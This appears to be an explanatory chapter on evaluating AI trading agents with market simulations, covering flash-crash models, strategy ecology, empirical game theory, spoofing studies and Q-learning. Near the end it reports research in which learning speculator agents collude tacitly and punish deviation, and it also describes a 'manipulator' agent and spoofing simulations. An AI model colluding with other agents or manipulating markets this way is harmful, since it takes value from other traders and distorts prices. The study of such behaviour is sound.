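| 1 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 99.20 | 4.00 | −8.00 | 98.60 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.40 | 99.56 | 5.60 | −3.20 | 98.84 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 0.72 | 99.81 | 4.64 | 1.92 | 99.50 |

The immediate impact is 1.00 in both markets, so a test that measured only immediate impact would find no difference between them. When *c* is 0.8, the trend followers deepen the fall to 1.40. They then buy as the price recovers, and it overshoots to 100.82 in period 6 before the swings fade. The fall deepens whenever *c* is above 0.4, because the trend followers' first sales then exceed the value traders' purchases. The swings stop fading only when *c* reaches 1, so between 0.4 and 1 the market amplifies the order but remains stable.

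In this example, the value traders always know that the asset is worth 100. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, varies how closely traders keep to such a value. The traders who supply waiting orders place them around a reference price,

*p*<sub>ref</sub> = *φV* + (1 − *φ*)*m*,

where *V* is the fundamental value, *m* is the current mid price and *φ* is the strength of the tie to value. If *V* is 100 and a sale has pushed *m* down to 99, traders with *φ* = 1 centre their orders on 100 and help to restore the price. Traders with *φ* = 0 centre them on 99, as if nothing had happened.

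The market also contains 30 investors who bought with borrowed money and have to sell if the price falls too far. Their leverage *λ* is the value of their holdings divided by their own money. The maintenance margin *μ* is the smallest share of the holdings that their own money may cover. The first forced sale comes after a fall of

*B* = (1/*λ* − *μ*)/(1 − *μ*).

With leverage of 8 and a margin of 10%, a fall of 2.8% is enough. Lowering the margin to 5% raises this to 7.9%.

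With *φ* = 1 and no outside orders, even investors with leverage of 8 never had to sell. When Novotny added a burst of outside selling to a fully anchored market, investors breached their margins 89 times during the burst but not afterwards, and the price recovered. With *φ* = 0 and leverage of 8, a crisis developed without any outside order, and one side of the order book was empty for 66% of the simulated events.

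Novotny tested the outside selling only in the fully anchored market, so the study doesn't show how much worse the effect of the same selling would be with *φ* near 0. A market that crashes by itself also complicates paired runs, because if the run with an AI agent crashes, the run without it may crash too, perhaps a little later. One crash therefore proves little about the agent, and the researcher has to compare how often crashes occur and how severe they are with and without it.

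### How the background traders change what an agent learns

Background traders also affect which strategy an agent should use. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* trains an agent to sell 20 or 60 lots within 150 seconds, during which the whole market trades roughly 100 lots. Every 15 seconds, the agent divides its remaining lots between a market order, limit orders at several prices, and lots it keeps out of the order book for now.

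The researchers trained the trading agent in three markets. The first contained only noise traders. The second added traders who watch the order book for an imbalance between buy and sell orders. The third also had a trader that buys or sells steadily in one direction. The researchers call this last trader "strategic", but it follows a fixed timetable and does not respond to other traders.

The table gives the average result for 60 lots, in ticks (the smallest possible price steps) per lot, compared with selling everything at the initial best bid:

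| Background traders | One limit order at the start | Equal pieces over time | Learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −1.09 | −1.40 | −0.72 |
| Noise traders and imbalance watchers | −3.36 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| The same, with a steady buyer or seller | −2.51 | −1.45 | +0.23 |

Of the two simple strategies, placing all 60 lots in the book at the start works better than selling in equal pieces when the other traders are noise traders. Once some traders watch the book, it works much worse than selling in equal pieces, because those traders see the large sell order and sell first. A limit order can therefore move the price before anyone accepts it.

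The learned strategy depends on the other traders in the market. Against noise traders, the agent places its limit orders close to the best bid, and when it has 60 lots to sell, it also uses market orders. When imbalance watchers are present, it sells the 60 lots more slowly, places more orders further from the best price and keeps many lots out of the book. In the third market, it sells quickly if the steady trader is selling and waits if that trader is buying.

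An agent trained only against noise traders would probably learn to display large orders, which could be expensive in a real market. Adding more responsive traders corrects this particular mistake, but how much the agent should hide depends on how strongly they respond. The study measures imbalance as

*I* = (*V*<sub>bid</sub> − *V*<sub>ask</sub>)/(*V*<sub>bid</sub> + *V*<sub>ask</sub>),

where *V*<sub>bid</sub> and *V*<sub>ask</sub> are the quantities waiting to buy and sell, with more weight on orders near the best price. If both are 60 and the agent adds 60 lots at the best ask, *I* falls from 0 to −1/3. With the researchers' settings, imbalance watchers then send market sell orders about six times as often as noise traders do. The researchers chose the strength of this response themselves, so the agent has learned how much to hide from these particular traders.

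### The 2010 Flash Crash and its simulations

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The report on this "Flash Crash" by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concentrates on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. According to the extract from the report in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an institutional investor began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. It used a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

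At first, buyers absorbed the sales, including high-frequency traders, whose programs can trade hundreds of times a second (CNNMoney, 2010). The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume and made the investor's program sell faster.

The strength of this feedback depends on how much trading each sale provokes. Suppose that unrelated trading comes to *N* contracts a minute, and that every contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading, including the sale itself. Its sales *S* then follow

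*S*<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.09(*N* + *kS*<sub>t</sub>).

Sales level off at 11% of *N* when *k* is 2 and at 32% when *k* is 8. When *k* is above about 11, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

Not everyone blamed the seller. CME, the exchange that lists the E-mini, replied that the order made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was running, according to the text reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit" and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers. Researchers can rerun that afternoon without the order only in a simulation.

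In *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012) built such a simulation from several classes of zero-intelligence traders and reported that it confirmed the leading explanation of the crash. *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future* (Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) describes the simulated traders, which the researchers based on the regulators' data. Only 16 of the about 15,400 real traders were high-frequency traders, but they accounted for 38% of the volume. In the model, high-frequency traders tend to buy when bids outnumber asks and sell when asks outnumber bids. The researchers scaled the market down to 1/32 of its real size.

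In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (2024), Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues object that the 2012 model reproduced only the rough shape of the crash. Their model advances in steps of a tenth of a second and contains value traders, two kinds of trend follower, noise traders and market makers. They fitted it to prices from the morning of 6 May, then added a program that began selling at 2:30 pm at 9% of the previous minute's volume.

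For almost 11 minutes, the market makers bought most of what the program sold, and the price fell by 2.6%. Many of them then reached their inventory limits, stopped bidding and began to sell. Other market makers bought these contracts, reached their own limits and sold in turn. The price fell by another 4.2% in under two minutes, and for a time the order book had no bids. The price recovered once it was low enough for value traders to buy everything on offer. The total fall was about 7%, close to the real one.

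Gao and colleagues then varied one condition at a time:

- **The seller's share of volume.** Raising it made the crash deeper up to about 5%. Beyond that, the depth barely changed, because the program had a fixed number of contracts to sell and value traders bought them once the price was low enough.
- **The market makers' inventory limit.** Raising the limit to about 8,000 contracts made the crash deeper, since the market makers had more to dump when they reached it. Higher limits made the crash smaller, because fewer market makers reached them.
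- **The speed of value traders.** By default, each could act only once every 100 steps, while market makers could act at every step. When value traders could act just as often, the crash shrank to a small shock.

These experiments give a plausible account of how one order could cause a crash, and they show that its effect depends heavily on the other traders' limits and speeds. They are weaker evidence about what caused the real crash. Gao and colleagues tuned the seller's settings, the inventory limit and the value traders' speed to produce a realistic crash, then varied those same conditions in their experiments. Their seller also had 120,000 contracts, 60% more than the real seller.

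The simulated recovery may also come partly from the model's inputs. Value traders in the model bought and sold according to a fundamental value that the researchers had estimated with a Kalman smoother, which uses data from both before and after each moment. The value these traders acted on may therefore have already reflected the real market's recovery.

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and Roventini, 2014) models a different mechanism, in which high-frequency traders help cause flash crashes by producing wide spreads and by selling at the same time. When they cancel orders more often, crashes become more frequent but shorter. Since more than one set of rules can generate a crash and a recovery, reproducing that pattern does not show which set operated in 2010.

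Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used an agent-based simulation to look for warning signs of a flash crash in the order book, then confirmed them in real order data that identified the traders. They concluded that such signs could indicate a likely crash about a minute in advance. This suggests that the simulated book resembles a real one shortly before a crash, though it doesn't test how the market would respond to a new kind of trader.

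Most of these models cover a single asset. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) connects several order books through investment funds that hold the same assets and have borrowed to buy them. If a seller pushes down one price, a fund that loses money may have to sell everything it owns, which spreads the fall to markets where the original seller never traded. A paired test with only one asset would miss this part of an AI agent's effect.

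### How one strategy's profit depends on the others

These experiments mostly cover a day or less. Over longer periods, a newcomer can also change how much money the other traders have, and therefore how strongly they respond to its later orders. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) studies this process by treating strategies like biological species and the money invested in them like populations. It builds on Farmer's earlier *Market force, ecology and evolution*, which describes markets as a web of who profits from whom.

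Their market has one stock, one bond and three strategies: value investing, trend following and noise trading. It has no order book. Each day, the model finds the price at which total demand for the stock equals the supply. The researchers hold each strategy's wealth constant during a long run, record its average return, then repeat the run with slightly different amounts. This gives

*G*<sub>ij</sub> = ∂*π*<sub>i</sub>/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>,

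the change in strategy *i*'s return *π*<sub>i</sub> as strategy *j*'s share of total wealth *w*<sub>j</sub> increases.

When noise traders hold about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%, all three earn about 2% a year. Near that point, another percentage point of wealth in trend following lowers trend followers' annual return by about 0.19 percentage points, because they compete for the same opportunities. It raises value investors' return by about 0.22 points. Each strategy gains when another grows, because the growing strategy creates mispricing that the others can exploit.

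With 55% of the wealth in value investing and 19% in trend following, more trend following instead slightly lowers value investors' return, while more value investing still raises trend followers' return. Scholl and colleagues compare this to the relationship between predators and prey. A new AI fund that follows trends could therefore help value investors in one market and harm them in another, even if the trading rules are the same in both.

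The researchers also let the strategies reinvest their profits. On average, wealth moved towards the point of equal returns, but very slowly and with large random swings. It moved slowly partly because investors need a long time to tell skill from luck. The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's return by its volatility, and detecting an advantage of Δ*S* in this ratio takes about (*s*/Δ*S*)² years, where *s* is the required number of standard deviations. For an advantage of 0.1 and two standard deviations, that is 400 years.

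In a simulated history of 200 years, the three strategies' wealth explained 79% of the variation in price volatility. Volatility was higher when trend followers had more money and lower when value investors did. The most volatile periods came when value investors suddenly lost much of their money. An AI agent that took money from value investors could therefore leave them less able to buy the next time it made a large sale.

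Scholl and colleagues call this a toy model. Testing it would require records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can obtain. I find the model more useful as a warning about paired runs than as a forecast. A result obtained with one distribution of wealth may not hold after the newcomer changes that distribution.

### Traders who cannot change their rules

Money moves between strategies in the ecology model, but the strategies stay the same. An experiment by Hayes and colleagues shows how much keeping strategies fixed can matter. The SEC was considering a rule that would make traders leave each order in the book for a minimum time. High-frequency traders objected that the rule would expose them to more risk, so they would place orders further from the best price and spreads would widen.

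Hayes and colleagues tested minimum times of up to 1.25 seconds in their E-mini model. Volatility fell and the spread narrowed slightly. These results don't refute the objection, because the simulated traders drew their order prices from the same distributions whatever the rule, so they could not respond as the real traders said they would. The researchers acknowledge that real traders would most likely change their behaviour, but think it impractical to estimate how without knowing their strategies.

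In a market where the other traders follow fixed rules, paired runs with and without the AI agent can show mechanical and rule-based reactions, but not how traders would change their rules in response. For example, a simulated market maker that keeps losing money to the agent will still set its quotes by the same rule.

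## Traders who choose their strategies in response to one another

A market maker that keeps losing money to an AI agent would normally change its strategy. But its best new strategy depends on what the other traders do, and their best strategies depend on what it does. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only its own. In textbook games, the analyst writes down every player's payoffs. Nobody can do that for an order book with dozens of traders, but a simulator can estimate the payoffs.

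Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Michael Wellman and colleagues at the University of Michigan have developed since the early 2000s, models traders who choose their strategies in response to one another. In their survey of the method, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) say they are mainly interested in the outcomes that follow when traders act in their own interest. They don't rely on simulation alone because an agent-based model can produce a very wide range of outcomes if the modeller is free to choose the traders' behaviour.

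### From simulations to a table of payoffs

The method has five steps:

1. The analyst lists candidate strategies. A strategy is a complete trading rule with all its settings, and in the studies below a trader keeps it for the whole simulated session.
2. The simulator runs each relevant combination of strategies thousands of times, with different random news and arrival times.
3. The analyst records the average payoff of each strategy in each combination.
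4. A computer finds the Nash equilibria of this table. One common method starts with a mix of strategies and increases the share of those that earn more than average, until all the strategies still in use earn the same.
5. The analyst searches for a strategy outside the table that would earn more against the traders in an equilibrium. If one turns up, it joins the list and the process returns to step 2.

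In a mixed equilibrium, each trader picks a strategy at random with certain probabilities. Researchers often read these probabilities as shares of the population, so "60% learn from the order book" means each trader does so with probability 0.6.

The payoffs in the next table are illustrative. Two background traders each decide whether to hold out for a large profit on every trade or accept a small one. The newcomer is an AI agent that always offers to buy and sell at reasonable prices.

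| Background traders' choices | Payoffs without the AI agent | Payoffs with the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold out for a large profit | 6 each | 5 each |
| One holds out, the other accepts a small profit | 9 for holding out, 5 for accepting | 6 for holding out, 7 for accepting |
| Both accept a small profit | 8 each | 7 each |

Without the agent, holding out is better whatever the other trader does. It earns 6 instead of 5 if the other holds out, and 9 instead of 8 if the other accepts a small profit. Both therefore hold out and earn 6 each, although they would earn 8 each if they both accepted small profits. Once the agent arrives, a trader who holds out loses business to it. Accepting a small profit now earns 7 whatever the other trader does, while holding out earns only 5 or 6, so both traders switch and earn 7 each.

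A paired run with fixed rules would compare 6 with 5 and suggest that the agent harms the other traders. Comparing the equilibria before and after its arrival gives 6 and 7, so the traders gain. Write *u*(*s*) for a trader's payoff without the agent and *u*′(*s*) for its payoff with the agent, where *s* is the old equilibrium and *s*′ the new one. Then

*u*′(*s*′) − *u*(*s*) = [*u*′(*s*) − *u*(*s*)] + [*u*′(*s*′) − *u*′(*s*)].

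The first bracket is −1 and contains the mechanical and rule-based reactions. The second is +2 and contains the strategic reaction, which a fixed-rule test leaves out. The second bracket can also be negative, because traders who each make their own best choice can all end up worse off, as they did by holding out before the agent came.

An analyst can tell whether traders would want to change their strategies without solving for the new equilibrium. The regret of a set of strategies is the most that any one trader could gain by changing its own:

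regret(*s*) = max over *i* and *a* of [*u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *s*<sub>−i</sub>) − *u*<sub>i</sub>(*s*)],

where *a* is an alternative strategy for trader *i* and *s*<sub>−i</sub> is what everyone else does. It is zero at an equilibrium. In the example, the regret of "both hold out" rises from 0 to 2 when the agent arrives. When every trader uses a single strategy, calculating regret requires only the combinations in which one trader deviates, so it is much cheaper than filling in the whole table.

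### Keeping the table small

If *n* interchangeable traders each choose one of *m* strategies, there are (*n* + *m* − 1)!/[*n*!(*m* − 1)!] possible combinations. In *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017) had 25 background traders and 13 strategies, which gives about 1.9 billion combinations. They wanted at least 20,000 runs of each combination they used.

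They therefore replaced the 25 traders with five players. To find a strategy's payoff in this smaller game, they simulated the full market with one trader using that strategy and the other 24 split into four blocks of six, each block using the strategy of one of the other four players. This left 6,188 combinations, and they needed to simulate only some of them.

The technique is called deviation-preserving reduction because it keeps the effect of one trader changing its strategy. A cruder reduction, in which each player controls five traders, would test whether five traders gain by switching together, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires that no trader gain by switching alone.

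The reduction is not guaranteed to be accurate. Wellman and colleagues report that Brinkman (2018) applied it to financial markets with up to 216 traders and found that the regret it introduced was small compared with the models' random variation. However, in one of Wah and colleagues' markets with four market makers, the market makers broke even or made slight profits in the small game but made small losses when the researchers simulated the full market.

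### When some orders are misleading

Spoofing, which is illegal in the United States, means placing large orders without intending to trade, to give others a false impression of demand. It can work only if other traders watch the order book, so Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, let the background traders decide whether to watch it.

Their market has 28 or 65 background traders, who choose among 11 strategies. Seven are zero-intelligence strategies, and the other four are versions of heuristic belief learning, in which traders learn from the order book. The researchers tested nine environments that differ in how much the fundamental value moves and how accurately traders can observe it, with 20,000 runs for each combination of strategies.

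When no one placed misleading orders, some traders learned from the order book in 16 of the 18 markets. Learning was most common where there were many traders to learn from, the value moved little, and traders' own observations were poor.

Wang and Wellman then added misleading buy orders while everyone kept the same strategy. Prices rose in every market that contained learners, though by at most a few dozen on a price of around 100,000. They rose more with 28 traders than with 65. The effect grew over time where learners were the majority, because their higher-priced orders kept confirming each other's mistaken beliefs, but other traders gradually corrected it where learners were a minority. In simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm in markets where trading was easy, which also suggests that thin markets are more vulnerable.

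Surplus, meaning traders' total gains from trade, also changed little. In a longer journal version of the study, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) report that in the markets with 28 traders, the learners lost an average of 184 in total, while the others gained 19. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net losses are about 0.9% and 0.5% of the largest possible surplus.

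Heuristic belief learners don't revise their estimate of the asset's value when they see other traders' orders, so a population of traders who do could react more strongly.

When Wang and Wellman recalculated the equilibria to let traders adjust their strategies to the misleading orders, fewer traders generally learned from the order book, but some still did in most markets. Surplus usually remained lower than without those orders. In two of the markets with 65 traders, both with very inaccurate observations, the effect on surplus was negative with fixed strategies but became ambiguous once traders could adjust.

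The study's other results suggest why. In the same two markets, traders achieved a higher surplus when nobody could learn from the order book. Learning there apparently benefited each trader individually but lowered the total surplus, as holding out did in the illustrative table. Orders that discouraged learning could therefore partly offset the harm they caused.

Wang and colleagues give more detailed figures for three environments, using a shorter list of seven strategies. The table shows the share of traders who learn from the order book in each equilibrium they found, with the baseline equilibrium first:

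| Environment | Learners without misleading orders | Learners with misleading orders |
|---|---|---|
| Stable value, very inaccurate observations | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% |
| Moderate changes in value, moderately accurate observations | 99%; 75%; 73% | 63%; 78%; 73% |
| Volatile value, accurate observations | 77%; 66%; 57%; 56%; 50%; 38% | 69%; 61%; 41%; 32%; 30% |

The baselines show a large fall in the moderate environment, from 99% to 63%. But a change from the 75% equilibrium to the 78% one would suggest that misleading orders slightly encourage learning. In the volatile environment, the shares are lower overall, but the two ranges overlap. The finding that learning survives is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much it declines.

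### A fast trader between two exchanges

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges and most traders see prices with a short delay. A seller on exchange A has just offered a share at £10.00. A buyer willing to pay £10.02 hasn't seen the offer yet and places a bid on exchange B. A faster trader buys on A, sells on B and keeps the 2 pence difference. On a single exchange, the buyer and seller would have traded directly.

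Such a trader, called a latency arbitrageur, takes money that the buyer and seller could have shared, but it also connects two people who might otherwise have missed each other, so it isn't obvious whether it does harm. Wah and Wellman (2016), in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, simulated one infinitely fast arbitrageur among zero-intelligence traders on two exchanges. They estimated payoffs for many combinations of strategies and compared the equilibria.

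Splitting the market and adding the arbitrageur reduced total surplus and made it harder to trade at good prices. This loss was measured after the regular traders had adjusted their strategies, though they could choose only from the list. It doesn't include what real firms spend on speed, which the model left out. The researchers also tested a market that collects orders and matches them at regular intervals. This improved efficiency and removed the opportunity for latency arbitrage, because being slightly faster no longer matters.

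### Who gains when a market maker enters

A market maker lets buyers and sellers trade even if they arrive at different times. In the earlier example of allocative efficiency, the buyers valued a unit at 120 and 90, and the sellers had costs of 60 and 100. If all four bid or ask exactly those amounts and the 120 buyer happens to meet the 100 seller first, the 90 buyer is left to trade with the 60 seller, and the total gain is 50 instead of 60.

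A market maker that bids 94 and asks 96 would buy from the 60 seller and sell to the 120 buyer, raising the total gains from trade to 60. It keeps 2, so the traders get 58. If its spread were 12, they would get only 48, less than they would without it. Wah and colleagues show that if the four traders arrive in random order, the market maker benefits them on average only if its spread is less than two-thirds of the 10 that a bad order wastes, or about 6.7.

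Real traders also adjust what they ask for, so the researchers computed equilibria with and without a market maker in 30 environments. Each environment had 25 or 66 background traders and ran for between 1,000 and 24,000 time steps. The traders' strategies differed mainly in how much profit they demanded per trade. The market maker chose among seven strategies with different spreads and distances between its orders.

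A single market maker was profitable in every environment, and total surplus, including its profit, rose in all but a few comparisons. The other traders were clearly better off in nine of the 18 environments with 25 traders and worse off in two. In the remaining seven, whether they gained depended on which equilibria one compared.

Two of the environments show the contrast. In both, each background trader arrives about once every 2,000 steps on average:

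| Market | Traders' surplus, no market maker | Traders' surplus, one market maker | Market maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 traders, 1,000 steps | 1,041 to 1,351 | 1,593 to 1,596 | 285 to 320 |
| 66 traders, 24,000 steps | 41,563 to 42,413 | 38,817 to 39,367 | 3,668 to 4,249 |

In the short session, many traders get one chance to trade or none, so an offer that is always available helps them a lot. In the long session, traders return about 12 times and can find most good trades themselves. The market maker still raises the total slightly, but it takes more from the traders than it adds. Wah and colleagues suggest that the market maker benefits from fresher information, since it updates its orders about every 200 steps.

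The traders' strategic reaction is clearest in the short session. The typical profit they demanded (the midpoint of the range they drew it from) fell from 371 or 750 in the equilibria without a market maker to between 115 and 164 with one. The researchers attribute this to traders no longer needing to bid so defensively against later arrivals with newer information. A paired run with fixed rules would not have shown this change, because it would have kept the traders' demands at the old level.

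Competition between market makers had a more consistent effect. The researchers tested two market makers in seven environments with 25 traders. In each environment, every equilibrium they found gave the background traders a higher surplus than any equilibrium with one market maker or none, because the competitors quoted narrower spreads. This is the study's most convincing result, since it doesn't depend on which equilibrium the market reaches. A test of a single AI market maker could therefore find that it harms other traders when two competing ones would help them.

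### Objections and replies

**The analyst chooses the list of strategies.** An equilibrium of the table need not be an equilibrium of the market, because an unlisted strategy might beat it. Wang and colleagues call their equilibria provisional for this reason. In one experiment, they added versions of the learning strategy that ignore orders at the prices where misleading ones are most likely to appear. In the stable environment, misleading orders had reduced surplus from about 42,100 to 41,690 in the baseline equilibria. The longer list also had an equilibrium in which everyone used one of the new versions and the loss disappeared, with surplus at about 42,120.

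Researchers usually respond by automating the search for new strategies. In 2006, Phelps and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for a trading strategy that performed well against an existing equilibrium. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced policy-space response oracles, now one of the most popular versions of the method, which often uses reinforcement learning for the search. The computer finds an equilibrium for the current table, trains a new trader to earn as much as possible against that equilibrium, adds the trader's strategy to the table and repeats.

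Searching for better strategies through training removes much of the analyst's influence over the list of strategies, and makes an equilibrium more credible when the search fails to beat it. But a failed search doesn't prove that no better strategy exists, because the training may have gone badly, and analysts can't tell from the payoffs alone whether it did. Each new strategy also adds many combinations to simulate. In an updated version of their survey, Wellman and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Shao and colleagues that predicts the missing payoffs and deliberately favours equilibria that the existing simulations support well. This saves computing time, but it could also steer the analysis away from behaviour that nobody has simulated yet.

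**There may be several equilibria**, and they can even lead to opposite answers to a policy question. Wang and colleagues simulated an exchange that hides the best prices in the order book to make misleading orders less effective, and let the manipulator choose whether to place such orders. In the volatile environment, hiding one price level on each side produced two equilibria. In one, 66% of background traders learned from the book and the manipulator never placed misleading orders. In the other, 48% learned from the book and the manipulator always placed them.

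Wah and colleagues account for multiple equilibria by reporting a range for the market maker's effect. For the low end, they subtract the best outcome without a market maker from the worst outcome with one. For the high end, they subtract the worst outcome without a market maker from the best outcome with one. If both differences have the same sign, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the choice of equilibrium. However, the range covers only the equilibria they found, and their search did not cover every combination of strategies.

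**Real traders may not be in equilibrium.** The method assumes that traders have already found their best strategies, but it doesn't describe how or how quickly they find them. Scholl and colleagues' calculation suggests that investors could need centuries to detect a modest advantage in a volatile strategy. High-frequency firms with steady daily profits would detect an advantage much sooner. Some traders may also be unable to switch strategies because of their mandate or technology.

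Defenders of the method can argue that fixed rules are also an assumption, and often a less plausible one. If an AI agent's arrival leaves other traders with a regret of 2 on a payoff of 5, as in the illustrative table, they would probably respond eventually. If the regret is tiny, they may well keep their current strategies, and the fixed-rule result is probably the better guide. A tester could therefore report the fixed-rule result as an estimate of the agent's effect on its first day and the new equilibrium as a possible long-run outcome. Simulating the period in between requires a model of how traders learn.

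## Traders that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning lets modellers simulate how traders arrive at their strategies, because each simulated trader adjusts its behaviour according to its past profits. Firms can also build real AI trading agents this way, so a simulated trader that learns may resemble them more closely than one that follows hand-written rules.

### How Q-learning works

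The simplest common method is Q-learning. The trader keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action it can take. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each trade, the trader updates one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [reward + *ρ* × best *Q* in the next situation].

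The learning rate *α* is the weight on the latest experience, and the discount factor *ρ* is the weight on future profits. Suppose the old entry is 10, the learning rate is 0.1, the trade earns 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best entry in the next situation is 8. The new entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 8) = 10.12. The entry rises because the trade's profit plus the discounted future profits is 11.2, which is more than the old entry of 10.

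The trader usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes it explores by picking one at random. Without exploration, it might never discover that an action with a low entry is good. Modellers normally reduce exploration over time.

The learning rate also determines how long the trader remembers. At 0.1, an experience loses half its weight after about seven further updates of the same entry. At 0.01, that takes 69 updates, so a few unlucky trades matter much less, but learning is slower.

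### Why several learners disturb each other

A single Q-learner in a market with fixed rules will eventually find its best action if it tries every action often enough and gradually lowers its learning rate. This is no longer guaranteed when the other traders are learning too. Suppose trader B rarely sells in the morning, and trader A learns that selling then earns 4. B later learns to sell in the morning too, and A's morning sales now earn only 1. A's estimate of their value will be too high until A has made many more of them. Once A cuts back, morning sales become more profitable for B, so B's estimate is also out of date. The two may settle into stable behaviour, but they may not, and the result may not be an equilibrium even if they do.

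Learners can only disturb each other like this if they share a market and their trades move its price, which isn't true of every study with several learners. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) trains three types of trader on hourly cryptocurrency prices: a cautious arbitrageur, a "manipulator" that earns a bonus for frequent trading, and a trend follower. The study defines "stress" as hours in which the strategy itself lost more than 2%. The trend follower had the most frequent episodes of stress and the manipulator the longest. However, each trader learned alone in market replay, so its trades never moved the price. As the researchers acknowledge, the study cannot show how one type affects the others.

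### Two informed traders with a reason to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study Q-learners whose trades do move the price. In each period of their simulation, a new asset trades once and then pays out its value. The market has four kinds of participant:

- two speculators, who know the asset's value before they trade;
- noise traders, whose combined order is random;
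- "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, whatever the asset is worth that day;
- a market maker, who sees the total order from speculators and noise traders but not who sent what, and sets the price.

Only the speculators are Q-learners. The market maker adapts by a simpler method, re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods.

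The speculators' problem is that each one's buying raises the price that both pay. In the following illustration, the asset is worth £1.20 more than its long-run average, and each share the speculators buy raises the price by 0.1 pence:

| Speculators' behaviour | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses its best order given the other's | 400 each | 80p | £160 each |
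| They act as a cartel and maximise joint profit | 300 each | 60p | £180 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 450 and 300 | 75p | £202.50 and £135 |

A speculator that cheats gains £22.50 once. If both speculators then go back to competing, the cheat loses £20 in each period of competition. With a discount factor of 0.95, one period costs it only £19, but two cost about £37, which is enough to deter cheating. A cartel can therefore survive without any agreement if each speculator expects the other to punish cheating for long enough. Cheating is hard to detect, however, because the speculators see only the price, which noise traders also move.

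Dou and colleagues measure profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 is the cartel. Their learners scored above 0 at every noise level tested, and scored highest when noise was either low or high. In the low-noise market they examine most closely, the average score was about 0.75. A full cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors, so the learners' profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

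### Punishment when noise is low

To find out why the learners traded so cautiously, the researchers disturbed markets in which learning had finished. They first added an unexpected order that moved the price against the speculators. An order about 0.25% of the size of a speculator's average order did not change how the speculators traded. After an order of 2.5% or more, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount for 2.5% and 15%. They were still slightly more aggressive a period later. Traders behave this way if a large enough price move triggers a punishment.

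In another test, the researchers forced one speculator to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more at the other's expense, but then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous price from the speculators' tables so that they could no longer react to it, and their extra profits fell to zero.

Neither program contains any idea of a cartel or a punishment. Dou and colleagues explain how the behaviour can arise from table updates alone:

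1. Early on, both speculators order at random. Large orders earn more on average, because a partner acting at random does not react to them.
2. As exploration fades, both place large orders. These cause large price moves, and the table entries for the situation after a large move settle at the low profits of competition.
3. After a moderate price move, a large order leads straight back to that unprofitable situation, so its entry keeps falling. The entry for a small order barely changes, because neither speculator is using it.
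4. Eventually the small order has the higher entry. Both speculators switch to it, earn more, and keep using it.

Large orders remain the preferred action after a large price move, so anyone who cheats sets off a period of competition.

This mechanism requires very little noise trading. In the simulations, it dominated when the standard deviation of the noise traders' order was below about 3 units, while the study's settings imply that a speculator's typical order was around 110 units. The mechanism also requires many information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker relies more on the order flow to work out the asset's value, so speculators have to keep their orders small relative to the noise, and they can no longer infer a rival's actions from the price.

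### Failed learning when noise is high

In noisier markets, the learners also traded less than competitors would, but for a different reason. Suppose a cautious order earns 10 on average and an aggressive one earns 11, and the table shows both correctly. Noise then makes one aggressive order lose 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring future profits, the entry for aggressive orders falls to 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−9) = 9. The trader switches to the cautious order and, once exploration has ended, doesn't try the aggressive one again, so the entry is never corrected.

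An equally lucky result of 31 would have raised the entry to 13, but the trader would then have kept placing aggressive orders, and later results would have brought the entry back towards 11. So only bad luck can have a permanent effect, by making the trader abandon an action. This happens more with aggressive orders because their profits vary more. Dou and colleagues call it over-pruning. They describe the outcome it produces as collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the low-noise outcome as collusion through "artificial intelligence".

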